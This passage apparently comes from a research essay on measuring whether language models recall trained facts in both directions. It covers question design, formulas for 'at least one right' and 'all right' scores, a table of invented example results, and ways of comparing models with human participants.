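The researcher should word each question in at least two ways, ask it in a separate conversation, and collect eight answers with thinking off and eight with thinking on. In multiple-choice questions, the right answer should appear twice in each of the four positions, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests. The wrong options should come from other facts in the training set, because otherwise the model could choose the right answer just because it looks familiar.

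A model can pass the backward recognition question using only forward connections. If the model's probabilities are accessible, the researcher should therefore also check whether the film's title alone makes Barrington's name more probable than the names of the other directors in the training set.

*Scoring.* A simple average of the answers would hide an important difference between knowledge that a model produces occasionally and knowledge that it produces every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measure both. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four close variants, and each model answers every question six times. It doesn't test the reversal of facts, but its scoring suits the purpose. If *c* of *n* answers are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, then

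chance that at least one of *k* answers is right = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

chance that all *k* answers are right = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose a model gives five right answers out of eight. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and five of those sets contain only right answers, so the chance that all four are right is 5/70, or 7%. The chance that at least one is right is 100%, because only three answers are wrong. The table applies the formulas to invented results for Barrington.

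| Question | Right out of 8 | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film from name, thinking off | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Name from film, thinking off | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Name from film, thinking on | 5 | 100% | 7% |

The first percentage column matters when testing for dangerous knowledge, since a user can ask repeatedly and may need only one right answer. The second matters when testing a model that people will rely on. The first column is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because someone guessing among four options will be right at least once in four tries 68% of the time.

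To score the whole fact, the researcher can multiply the "all four right" scores for its questions, as Kelly and colleagues do for each family of questions. The result gives the chance that the model answers every question correctly every time. The five best models in their study were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all sixteen answers in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average.

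A combined score can't show whether a model knows a fact in only one direction, and so consistently fails in the other, or is unreliable and fails now and then in both. The researcher should therefore also report each direction separately. In Kelly and colleagues' results, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got wrong.

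Berglund and colleagues assumed that people would pass the backward test. A researcher can test this assumption by having people read the same invented facts, half of them with the name first, and then asking each person about each fact in only one direction. Participants shouldn't know that backward questions are coming, and they should do another task between facts so that they can't rehearse. Response times also matter, because people who answer correctly but slowly may be reconstructing the answer from forward knowledge.

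Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They kept a question only if at least three of the four got it right, which made sense for a benchmark of easy tasks. A test of reversal shouldn't filter questions this way, because it would remove the facts that people find hard to recall backward and overstate how well people do. Even on the questions that were kept, people were right 90.8% of the time, so a model shouldn't have to score 100% to match them.

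People also remember their previous answers, whereas a model starts each conversation without that memory, so asking one person the same question eight times wouldn't measure consistency in the same way. The human scores are comparable with the model's accuracy on a single try, and the most informative comparison is how much each group's accuracy drops when the question changes direction.

Testers usually can't see a deployed model's training data, so their best substitute for invented facts is a set of harmless real facts from sources as obscure and specialized as those that contain the dangerous knowledge. If the model often recalls the harmless facts in only one direction, testers have reason to doubt that a wrong answer about a dangerous fact means the model doesn't know it.
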